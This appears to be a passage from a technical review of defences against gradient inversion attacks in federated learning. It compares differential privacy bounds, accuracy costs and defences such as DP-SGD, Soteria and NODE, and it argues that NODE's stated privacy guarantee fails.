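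Bourne and Allison's bound covers attackers who use such knowledge. Describe a sample by k numbers, let h be the entropy of that description in bits (how uncertain it is before training), and let I be the number of bits that training leaks about the sample. Apart from a small correction, the expected squared error is at least

$$\frac{k}{2\pi e}\,2^{\,2(h-I)/k}.$$

The bound on the typical error halves with every k bits of leakage. The description can be the pixels or the features that the LPIPS score compares. The attacker may know every other training sample, the distribution of the data and every intermediate model.

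At ε = 8, the lower bound on an attacker's typical pixel error ranged from 68% to 75% of the error from guessing the average image, across four image datasets. At ε = 16 on CelebA portraits, the bound was 51%, so reconstructions could be at most about 6 dB better on average than the mean face. These bounds apply to the average over the population, so an attacker may still reconstruct some unusual portraits much more accurately.

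*A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy* (2026) shows that reconstruction in linear regression becomes feasible when a different privacy parameter, ρ, is about equal to the input dimension d. For one step of Gaussian noise, ρ equals 1/(2σ²), so the threshold for CIFAR-10 images would be σ ≈ 0.013. That is about 13 times the noise multiplier in the *SPEAR++* test with 20 images and about 170 times the one in the test with 150. If neural networks behave similarly, preventing reconstruction would take far less added noise than σ = 1, but still much more than the *SPEAR++* tests used.

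### The cost in accuracy

How much accuracy the noise takes away depends mainly on how much data is available. On CelebA at ε = 16, Bourne and Allison's classifier was 96.1% accurate, one percentage point below the version without noise. *Securing Transfer-Learned Networks with Reverse Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) reports that with very small training sets, stopping even a weak attacker took so much noise that the model became much less accurate. A client with ten images can't use a large batch to reduce the noise in its average.

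Huang and colleagues report that early attempts to stop gradient inversion by adding noise lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 30%. They say pre-trained networks and batches of around 4,096 can reduce this drop in accuracy.

Other defences try to avoid this drawback by changing the gradient or the data to confuse attackers. Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, compared several on CIFAR-10. The table shows the model's accuracy and how similar the reconstructions were to the originals, measured by SSIM, where 1 means identical. CI-Net is an attack that uses an image-generating network, and IG is an older matching attack.

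| Defence | Accuracy | SSIM, IG | SSIM, CI-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| Discarding 90% of the gradient | 89.7% | 0.04 | 0.85 |
| Soteria (masks part of the last layer) | 89.2% | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| DP-SGD, noise scale 0.001 | 87.1% | 0.42 | 0.94 |
| DP-SGD, noise scale 0.004 | 85.1% | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| NODE | 90.3% | 0.03 | 0.24 |

Discarding most of the gradient almost completely stopped the older attack but left CI-Net's reconstructions close to the originals. Testing only against the older attack would have made the data seem safe. The networks used sigmoids, which favour CI-Net. In a comparison in *SPEAR*, the PSNR of CI-Net's reconstructions of ImageNet pictures fell from 38 dB with sigmoids to under 16 dB with ReLUs.

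NODE, Ren and Zhang's own defence, adds noise exactly perpendicular to the client's gradient and scales it so that the angle between the true and altered gradients is always the same. Training therefore still moves in a useful direction when the gradients become small, whereas noise of a fixed size would obscure them. In these tests, NODE protected the data better than DP-SGD and reduced accuracy less.

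Ren and Zhang also state that NODE provides the same differential privacy as DP-SGD, provided that no sample's gradient is longer than a fixed multiple of the average gradient. That assumption is doubtful because large gradients can cancel in the average. Even when it holds, the claim is wrong. An attacker who knows all the samples but one, and has two candidates for the last, can compute the batch gradient with each candidate. The altered gradient minus the true one is exactly perpendicular to the true one and has a known length relative to it. The wrong candidate's gradient will almost never meet both conditions, so the attacker can identify the right candidate despite the noise, which differential privacy with any finite ε and a small δ would prevent.
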